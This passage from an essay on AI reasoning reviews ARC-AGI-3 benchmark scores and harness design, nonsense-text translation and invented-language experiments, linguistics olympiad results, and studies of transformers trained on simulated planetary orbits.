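OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8 per cent in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay, called that figure scandalous for a model that could refute an Erdős conjecture. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent and, as The Decoder reported, solved five games that no model had solved before.

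On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the harness the foundation uses for every model and 99.9 per cent in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The other recent scores in the table are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

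| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as people do.

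On 4 December the foundation announced the results of its public competition, in which programs run offline and entrants must release them as open source. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model, compressed to fit on one graphics card. The agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, so that important information remained available when it no longer fitted in the model's context.

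### What each harness keeps

The standard harness gives every model the same short prompt, which says that it is playing a game, should try to win, and will have its whole reply carried over to the next turn. The harness provides no tools. After each move by an OpenAI model, it discarded the private reasoning behind the move and kept only the record of moves and the brief notes in the visible reply. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each takes at least one character, the model could see at most 42 grids. Opus 4.7 discovered a new mechanic in ar25 at step 227. If the same limit applied to its run, the harness had dropped what the model saw on the first level well before then, except for anything the model had copied forward in its notes.

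OpenAI changed two settings, neither of which contains any information about the games. One retained the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced one sixth as much output. With the new settings, it also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness.

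The foundation's Provider Adapter, the harness in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent, makes the same two changes. A third harness, PRO-LONG, came from a research partner and adds a sandbox where the model can write and run programs.

| Harness | What carries over between moves | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recent grids and moves, and its own visible notes | The game's controls |
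| Provider Adapter | The same, plus its private reasoning and summaries of older messages | The game's controls |
| PRO-LONG | Notes and programs that it has saved | The game's controls and a sandbox for code |

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that results depend heavily on where a model does its thinking. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent with private reasoning switched off and only 17.5 per cent with a little private reasoning, probably because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. There should be little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of the rise from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent probably comes from summarising old messages instead of losing them.

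The two sides disagreed about which harness is fair. The foundation defended its standard harness, arguing that identical conditions allow comparison between companies. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the benchmark and co-founded the foundation, drew a distinction that both sides seem able to accept, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can switch on. The foundation now publishes both scores.

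The adapter is the better test of whether a model can construct a frame, because the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next. A person who forgot every thought after each key press, and had only a few scribbled notes, would also keep wondering whether the game was Tetris. Forgetting may also be why GPT-5.5 kept returning to that question, although the foundation observed this in the special analysis mode. PRO-LONG gives the model too much help for a fair comparison, because the testers had no computer or even a scratch pad.

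*ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let a model search its own history with code. They developed it on three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, TR87, but on BP35 it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids without difficulty, and that a specially engineered harness may help with one game and do nothing for the next. A near-perfect average over the 55 hidden games rules out a failure like the one on BP35.

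### Astra's notation and tools

While playing, Astra chose which notes to carry forward and wrote them in its own shorthand. The game s5i5 has coloured mechanisms that can lengthen, shorten and turn. One of Astra's notes on it begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which records the level, a number for the current rotation, and the length of the mechanism drawn in colour 14. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for three changes in a fixed order. A third lists the coordinates of the cell to click for each operation. In another game, wa30, Astra's notes tracked the turn number, the player's position, which way the player faced, and whether the player was carrying anything.

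In PRO-LONG, Astra also wrote programs. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program that found routes, then added one for the combat rules and one that modelled the patrols. It wrote a fourth to compare Astra's predictions with what appeared on the screen.

In Li and colleagues' notation, NewtonBench supplied the frame, Σ, and left only the law, T, for the model to find. In s5i5, nobody told Astra that the game's state consisted of a rotation and several lengths, or that certain cells were controls. It had to work out both Σ and T from coloured squares, and get them right, because each level is a new case and wrong predictions use up moves. If the hidden games are as new as their designers intended, Astra met the definition of frame construction on a small scale.

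These games require only a limited change of framework, though, because the designers restricted them to core knowledge. Every game has lasting objects, a fixed space and rules that never vary by chance, all of which are concepts a model already has. Astra had to find out which objects there were and what they did, but no game required it to give up the idea of objects. In a game analogous to Einstein's step, treating patches of colour as things that persist and move would mislead the player, but the core-knowledge rule excludes such games.

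The notation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Opus 4.7 could have written its false theory of teleporting clicks just as compactly. "Hub" and "length" are old words for old ideas, so they do not meet Collins's demand for language that picks out a new kind of thing. Astra's program for checking predictions against the screen is stronger evidence, since a reasoner that compares its account with the facts has some protection against the error Opus made on ka59.

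In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar worlds, though he has long criticised language models for lacking such models. He thinks the main unknown is how robust this ability is, and he suspects that Astra will do best where its answers can be checked.

### Memory and training, or practice at a style

With fixed weights, changing the memory settings alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and raised Astra's score on the hidden ones from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Such gains would not be expected if an architectural gap had caused the low scores in the spring. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) explains only part of the change. In the standard harness, which was much the same for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7, so most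 of that difference must come from the models themselves.

A defender of the architectural claim could argue that Astra may be a new kind of model, since, as Marcus complains, little is known about how it works. A new component would explain the leap without showing that older designs were adequate. But it would not explain the results of the comparisons with fixed weights, and it doesn't easily explain Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56 using an openly available language model and a set of text files. These results don't refute Sutton's narrower complaint that language models cannot learn on the job, but a summary and some notes are evidently enough for a game that takes a person about eight minutes.

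One interpretation is that the models always had most of what they needed, and failed because they had poor memory and had not yet been trained to explore. The foundation partly anticipated this in its spring paper, predicting that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' products, as step-by-step reasoning had.

On the other reading, the models learned the style the games share. All 135 use the same grid, the same few controls and an easy first level. A model could pick up habits that suit every game, such as trying each key once, looking for a picture of the target and expecting each level to add something. In the terms used for the blicket detector, it would have acquired an overhypothesis about ARC games. The foundation had warned of this. It believes that companies' models had already absorbed its earlier puzzles, whether or not anybody intended it.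 Its evidence is that Gemini 3, given a puzzle as bare numbers, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer can also generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the solutions that pass a check.

A developer could do this, but that doesn't prove OpenAI did. In the competition, though, Frieder did use a kind of practice. For one of his two selected submissions, he trained the weights by reinforcement learning on recordings of his agents at work, although not on the test games. By contrast, ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs used a deliberately plain harness for its mid-competition entry, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images, and found hand-made tools harmful.

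Practice at a style of game could explain much of the gain from one model to the next, but it cannot by itself explain what happened when the weights stayed the same. Even a well-practiced model had to work out the rules of hidden games whose mechanics it had not seen before, and it did so faster than most people. The strong form of the hypothesis implied that it would fail.

The style reading is more convincing as an account of how far the ability extends. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 per cent here, usually failed to find and support the altered law in Yang and colleagues' simulated room, even with a warning and a clue. This may be partly because nobody tells the model there is a game to win in that room. The two tests also differ in how much the familiar frame gets right. In ls20, treating the game as Breakout fails immediately and in every respect. In the room, ordinary physics is correct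 about everything except one law, so a player who relies on it is rarely surprised. Physicists who relied on Newton's theory in 1907 were in the same position. Unfamiliar games are therefore a severe test of building a frame from nothing, but only a mild test of giving up one that nearly works.

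## Nonsense text, invented languages and linguistics puzzles

People who doubt that language models understand anything often say that the models only match patterns, continuing a text the way similar texts have continued before. If so, a model might seem unable to arrive at a frame missing from its training text, but that depends on how much a text can differ from familiar ones before matching fails. Language is a good place to test this because an experimenter can remove the familiar words and keep the familiar structure, or remove some of the structure as well.

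### Passages without their words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, took English passages and replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ed and -ing. One sentence about American law became "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint, the strith phlaint is whoaped". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated it as "If a state law conflicts with federal law, the state law is invalidated". A research assistant who read the nonsense version was reminded of Hammurabi's law code but got no further.

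The word "phlaint" occurs nine times in the passage. There are two kinds of phlaint, strith and sprarb, and the sprarb kind wins when they clash. The setting is a place with a two-word name. Each sentence could mean many things by itself, but very few subjects fit all of them.

The models' mistakes suggest that they were reconstructing the passage rather than recalling it. The original went on to discuss labels on hearing aids, but Gemini wrote about labels on cigarettes, and no model that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tried recovered the hearing aids. To rule out memory, they used a sports report on the day ESPN posted it. Gemini inferred from "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" that the subject was American football and that the player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards. But it named the wrong teams and turned "seven years of relative mediocrity" into "earlier seasons of steady growth".

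When the structure gave no further clues, the model filled in something typical, much as Zhang's models sometimes reverted to standard formulas. A little evidence could change what it filled in. Given a nonsense version of a Reddit post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about MSG in an American shop. When the experimenters restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that matched the original in almost everything except the type of meat. These are selected examples, and the full results are still to come.

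The two also had a model play *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure with a made-up vocabulary. The game rejected the model's first command, "Inspect glauds", as not "a dape I recognise". After ten minutes of play, the model defined "dape" as a recognised or valid command. Fans have posted dictionaries of the game online, but models without web access could not translate its words until they had played. The published transcript is less impressive than the definition, because when a creature "tunks" the player, the model tries to retaliate with "tunik", which is not a word in the game.

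Lupyan, a psychologist, and Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, conclude that pattern matching is part of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg's theory that speakers learn grammar as a stock of patterns, including fixed phrases such as "kick the bucket" and templates such as a subject, a verb and two objects. From a template alone, a reader of "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" can tell that some male did something to something. When the sentence appeared in a whole paragraph of nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". People similarly use context to read a blurred word. The two researchers also think ordinary human thought is not much more precise. Adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one, and people rely on numerals, diagrams and maps when they do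 reason rigorously.

That is a good reply to anyone who treats "mere pattern matching" as an argument in itself, but it stretches the term. If a pattern can be as abstract as "one kind of rule overrides another", almost any reasoning counts as matching, and using the term no longer identifies what a model can't do. The open question is whether a reasoner can combine known patterns into an account nobody has used before, and translating nonsense back into the original English doesn't test this.

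### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) accept that nearly everything a model does is pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as you like. They try to refute the stronger view that models use only surface regularities, such as which words tend to follow which. (Emily Bender and colleagues nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021.) Zimmerman's team described rules for invented languages in plain English, without examples of the result, and chose rules whose correct output looks very unlike normal text. They ran four models from 2024 and 2025 50 times on each rule: GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 (both with and without step-by-step reasoning).

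The first set of rules concerned stories. When GPT-4o was given an ordinary request for a story in English, the median share of its letter pairs that came from a list of rare ones was zero. The share was 0.2 per cent when the prompt contained the list but still asked for ordinary English, and 57 per cent when the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language. The model was therefore not just repeating what it had read in the prompt. In a second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with -qw, to every main verb. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs must have unrelated meanings, every model's verb pairs became less alike.

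The hardest tasks were translations from one invented system into another. In the first system, -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. So a past-tense word ending in -qw must end in -jx after translation, and a model that copied the ending would move the event into the future. The easier translation task combines about 15 such requirements and uses letters. The harder one combines about 17, and its answers are mostly digits and punctuation marks and share no characters with the prompt.

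The table gives a rough score from 0 to 1 that averages exact and near matches to the answer key.

| Model | Answers in letters | Answers in digits and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.380 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4o | 0.287 | 0.144 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.209 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3 | 0.196 | 0.010 |

The gaps between the models on the harder task are wider on a second measure, which compares short runs of characters in each answer with those in the key. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had zero. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally matched the key exactly, which is very hard to explain by surface regularities.

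Zimmerman and colleagues infer that a rule gets harder when a model cannot reuse familiar structure in familiar ways. The stories support this inference, because most models did worse at writing in rare letter pairs, which has only one main requirement, than on the verb rules, which have two or three. The researchers suspect that models tie a function such as marking tense too closely to the forms in which they learned it. Token counts may also contribute, since strange strings break into many more tokens than English does and a model must therefore get more steps right to produce the same length of text. The researchers call their comparisons of difficulty exploratory.

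The finding resembles frame default, since the models did best where familiar patterns still applied. But the top two rows of the table show the same network with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, its score fell by almost half when digits replaced letters, while with reasoning it hardly fell. Working through the problem in writing can therefore largely overcome the model's reliance on familiar forms. Because the prompt supplied every rule, the experiment tests whether a model can work within an unfamiliar frame, but not whether it can find one.

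### The linguistics olympiad

Linguistics puzzles do include that step, at least in part. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary-school students get words or sentences, with translations, from a language they have almost certainly never met. They have to work out the rules, use them to translate new examples, and explain them. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems from the 2026 contest before they were published. Members of the olympiad's jury graded the answers by the same scheme they used for the students.

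| Model or threshold | Jury score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 |
| *Lowest gold medal* | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 |
| *Lowest silver medal* | 58.4 |
| *Lowest honourable mention* | 35.3 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 |
| Top entry in a public contest with one small graphics card | 5.9 |

Opus would have come fourth. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* (2026) lists 14 gold medals among 255 participants, so fourth place is far above the level of a typical contestant, who has already been through national selection. The researchers left out Anthropic's Fable 5 over its data-retention terms, so that result isn't the limit of what models could do at the time. A year earlier, the doctoral student yongzx (2025) tested GPT-5 Pro without web access on part of the 2025 team contest in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International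 Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, and it got 8 of 98 items right. The gap between the two results is very large, though the team contest is a different test.

Some of the languages have short Wikipedia articles, so a model might have known a little about them. To check, Sánchez and colleagues tested seven models on the problems with the languages' names and background removed. The average score fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Scores fell reliably only for Yélî Dnye, a Papua New Guinean language whose name contains a word that contestants need for one of the answers.

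The jurors did notice a difference in the explanations, which is clearest in the problem on Yélî Dnye colour terms. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Solutions* (2026) explains the terms in two sentences. The words for black, white and red are formed by doubling the noun for something of that colour, and the other colour terms are comparisons, such as "like the sky" for light blue. In its explanations for the earlier assignments, Gemini reversed the first rule and derived the names of objects by doubling the names of colours. In the fourth assignment, which asked how the colour terms arise, it dropped that account and gave the correct one, including the comparisons.

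According to the jurors, people tend to build one compact analysis that covers all the data, while the models reason from one assignment to the next. The jurors also saw the models complicate an analysis to save it. In Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, the verb "call" has the stem -s-. Gemini took the stem to be -näs-, found a form without an n, and added a rule that the n disappears after w. Astronomers similarly proposed a planet, Vulcan, to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory of gravity. No model identified a short -a- that marks the less recent past in Komnzo, though some students did.

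The test's design explains some of this. Each assignment had its own prompt and asked for a separate explanation, so Gemini apparently couldn't see its answer to the previous one, whereas a student works on the whole problem for hours with all their notes at hand. The wording of the fourth assignment also gave a clue, because asking how colour terms arise implies that they come from something else, and Gemini had that relationship backwards. Students also learn from past problems and model solutions that the jury wants rules, not an account of how they found them. The models' prompt was less clear about this, since it asked how they had arrived at their answer but also told them to summarise their analysis and not to narrate at length. A fairer comparison would ask a model for one explanation of the whole problem, but nobody has yet reported how Opus would do.

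Even so, Gemini had the same Yélî Dnye data every time and reached the right explanation only when a question hinted at it. It could produce the better explanation but did not do so without that hint. This task, where being right mattered, shows the same pattern that Shigemura found with stories and magic.

### Whether people do anything different

The people in the jurors' comparison are gifted teenagers at their most careful. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compares how 142 ordinary adults and 46 language models reason about everyday events. Each question described a small scene and offered two ways to complete it. For example, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove.

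People chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Details that should make no difference had large effects. For example, 79 per cent of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew. People also did better when asked whether a city is still north of Ali after Ali turns around than when asked the same question about a painting. Carelessness does not explain the errors, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were about 3.8 times as likely to get it wrong when it came up again, and some defended their wrong answers.

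The models tended to fail where people did. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between human accuracy and the answers of Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, was 0.89. Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced one head's activity with its activity from a run on a slightly different sentence. They counted the head as tracking the relation if changing "North" to "South" affected the answer more, and as tracking the content if changing "painting" to "mountain" did. Switching off the content heads removed much of the models' similarity to people, while switching off the relation heads reduced it less than switching off random heads did.

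Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. The behaviour supports this better than the heads do. People's accuracy varied with the content of the questions, so it is not very surprising that the heads that respond to content are the ones that reproduce the variation, and nobody has tested the claim by switching off a mechanism in people. The scores also need careful interpretation. Confused people guessing between two options would score about 50 per cent, so a score below 1 per cent means that nearly everybody must have read the scene in the same way, probably by assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. That assumption would be sensible in conversation, since a speaker who mentions a stove usually has a reason, and the researchers grant that their questions are somewhat ambiguous.

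Sensible or not, people's answers fit the definition of frame default, because the question said where the stew was and they answered from a familiar scene of cooking. The usual contrast, in which people construct frames and models match patterns, therefore fails for everyday reasoning. The stronger models don't fit it either, since they kept to the facts stated in these questions. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent, both well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less than weaker models' answers did.

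Studdiford and Lupyan point out that the same person who gets the painting wrong can step back and see the mistake, an ability that the study's questions do not require. Einstein spent eight years doing this. If people construct frames only rarely, slowly and with effort, then comparing a model's quick answers with people's best work is a mistake.

### Finding a structure and devising one

Of these tests, the olympiad comes closest to requiring contestants to build a new explanatory framework, but its rules stop short of that. A problem has to be solvable without advanced linguistic concepts, and an explanation needs only school terms such as "suffix" and "verb". A language whose grammar required a category that no linguist had yet described would make a bad problem, just as a game without lasting objects would be unsuitable for ARC-AGI-3. Contestants have to discover that Yélî Dnye doubles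 nouns to form colour words, but linguists already know that languages sometimes double words, and a model will have read about it many times.

Reading blurred words has the same limit. A reader can restore a blurred word because they already know it. If nobody has ever used the word before, the reader may still work out its role in the sentence from context, but not what it refers to. Similarly, a doctor in 1850 could have worked out from the order in which people fell ill that something was passing between them, without knowing that it was a living thing.

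Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas answer that notations, maps and diagrams let a pattern-matching mind handle larger and more abstract patterns than it could alone. This plausibly explains how people have arrived at new frames. Einstein could hardly have written down general relativity without Riemann's mathematics of curvature, and a language model can use the same mathematics. But testing the idea would require a problem that the existing concepts of its field cannot solve, and puzzles with answer keys rarely meet that requirement.

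## Models trained on restricted data

Many problems in the history of science could not be solved with the concepts of the day, but current language models have read the solutions. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tries to get around this by stripping the technical terms from landmark discoveries and giving them to ordinary models as puzzles. This may not hide the discoveries well enough, since Gemini recognized a passage about American law from a nonsense version of it. Training a new model and controlling all its training data is more reliable. If the answer was never in that data, the model cannot be remembering it, and if the model fails, the experimenter knows what information it had.

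Some researchers train a small network entirely on simulated data from a world whose laws they know. Others build a historical cut-off model, a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date, and test it on a later discovery.

### A network that learned only orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict the motions of planets also learns why they move that way. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton derived the ellipses from a force that also explained things other than orbits.

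The network was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with 109 million adjustable weights. Its training data contained no text, only 20 billion tokens describing 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each system was represented as a list of positions, recorded every week in half the systems and every six months in the other half. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun). The network learned to predict the next token, as a language model does.

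The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the data. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

### The inductive-bias probe

A network can make good predictions without having learned Newton's laws. To find out what a network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from a few examples. Infinitely many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others, and this preference is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state and determine its future motion.

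The probe has five steps:

1. The researchers create 100 small data sets. Each one attaches numbers to 100 points on simulated orbits, using a different simple formula based on the state.
2. They take a fresh copy of the trained network for each data set and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, to predict those numbers.
3. They ask all 100 copies for predictions at the same new points.
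4. They compare the predictions for pairs of points. Points with nearly the same state should get similar predictions from each copy, and points with very different states usually should not.
5. They repeat the comparison with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and check whether the network treats the same pairs as similar.

The network did poorly. It often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

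In a simpler example of the method, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and the network reads only the moves (left, right or stay). From the first position, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second. The experimenters label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the network on a few examples. If the network tracks the walker's position, it should give both sequences the same label.

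Vafa and colleagues used this test and a similar one based on the board game Othello to compare five network designs trained on the same data. The claim of an architectural gap requires this kind of comparison. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Design | Line: same position, same answer | Line: different position, different answer | Othello: same board, same answer | Othello: different board, different answer |
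|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

On the line task, the transformer scored lowest on both measures. The other four designs update a running summary after each move, which suits tracking a position. But in Othello, the transformer scored best on one measure and second worst on the other. The design clearly matters, but none of the five did well throughout, and their ranking changed with the task.

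The Othello results also suggest a cause other than design, which is that the networks learned about as much of the board as their training rewarded. They had learned to predict the next move, and their top choice was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the whole board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

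The probe may underestimate what a network has learned. A transformer trained on Othello scored almost the same as an untrained one for giving equal boards equal answers, but much lower for telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). But the same training raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on the task of saying which colour had more pieces on the board, so the transformer must have learned a good deal about the board that the probe did not detect.

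### Forces that were not Newton's

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the orbit network could predict forces. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as *F* = *Gm₁m₂*/*r*², where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

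The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems, and tested it on 1,000 others. They applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that matches the data, to the model's predictions. On five samples of the predictions, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which does not contain the distance and varies by less than a factor of two. When the researchers applied the same method to the predictions of an oracle that had the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time.

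They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment shows that the network did not generalise by Newton's law, but it does not show that the network switched between laws. All five samples were random draws from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions followed no simple law, the program could easily have found a different formula in each draw.

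A possible objection is that the planets' masses could not be determined from the data the network had. The stars were at least 500 times as heavy as the planets, so a planet's mass had little effect on its path, though it does affect the force. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the network two force values from each test system, which were enough to determine the effect of the masses because these are constant within a system. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. That network did no better, and in the formula for its predictions, force fell exponentially with distance.

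### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to the way positions were turned into tokens, each standing for a bin of coordinates. A network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. When they tried to read each bin's coordinate from the internal representation of the network that Vafa's team had released, they got an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this inaccurately cannot accurately calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

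The bins were also coarse compared with the effect of gravity. The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly displacement by about 0.0146 astronomical units from one week to the next, which is roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 units). For Jupiter the change is about 27 times smaller. A few consecutive positions would therefore contain very little information about the force on most planets.

Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. Their transformer then predicted orbits well, but it did so as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse. When the model received the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When they restricted it to the last two positions,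 the result reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because, over a short interval Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)Δt²/|r(t)|³

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the star and *M* is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star. A network that sees only two positions can make its prediction by calculating the third term, which is the effect of the force.

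This result is evidence that transformers can represent Newton's force, but weaker evidence that they could discover it. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so they supplied part of the framework. They also made the problem easier by using a single star of fixed mass. They could read the force from the network's activity, but they acknowledge that they had to know what to look for and that the network didn't output any law.

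The network that could see 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A learner rewarded only for predicting orbits would therefore have had reason to prefer Kepler's account. Newton's theory is better because it also covers falling bodies and tides, but neither network had to predict such things during training. Zahavy similarly argues that Einstein had almost no prediction error to guide him.

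### Language models and an unlabelled force

Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force test to three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the Sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

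The task becomes easy once a model applies the inverse-square law of gravity. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. The squared distance from the Sun is 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. A second known point gives the same product, so the outcome must be 0.0212 divided by the squared distance. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), this is about 0.0000323.

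Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models. They did not need a new framework, but they failed to apply this famous one to a planet orbiting the Sun. As with the invisible particles in *DiscoverPhysics*, a tendency to fall back on famous explanations would have helped. The experiment was small and used models from 2025. Each model had to write out hundreds of numbers in its answer, so some of the errors may have been calculation mistakes.

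### Relativity as a test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on Philip Ball's report in *Nature*.

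*给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes a version of Hassabis's test with an earlier cut-off, 1901. The target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory that measurements of time and length depend on the observer's motion. The essay predicts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism but would fail to reach special relativity, because it would judge every solution by the standards of its old texts and so never question absolute time.

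But some texts from before 1901 did question absolute time. Ernst Mach attacked the idea in 1883, and in 1898 Henri Poincaré argued that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are simultaneous. A good collection of physics and philosophy from that period would include these doubts along with the standard view. A model trained on it would still have to build a theory from them, which neither Mach nor Poincaré had done by then.

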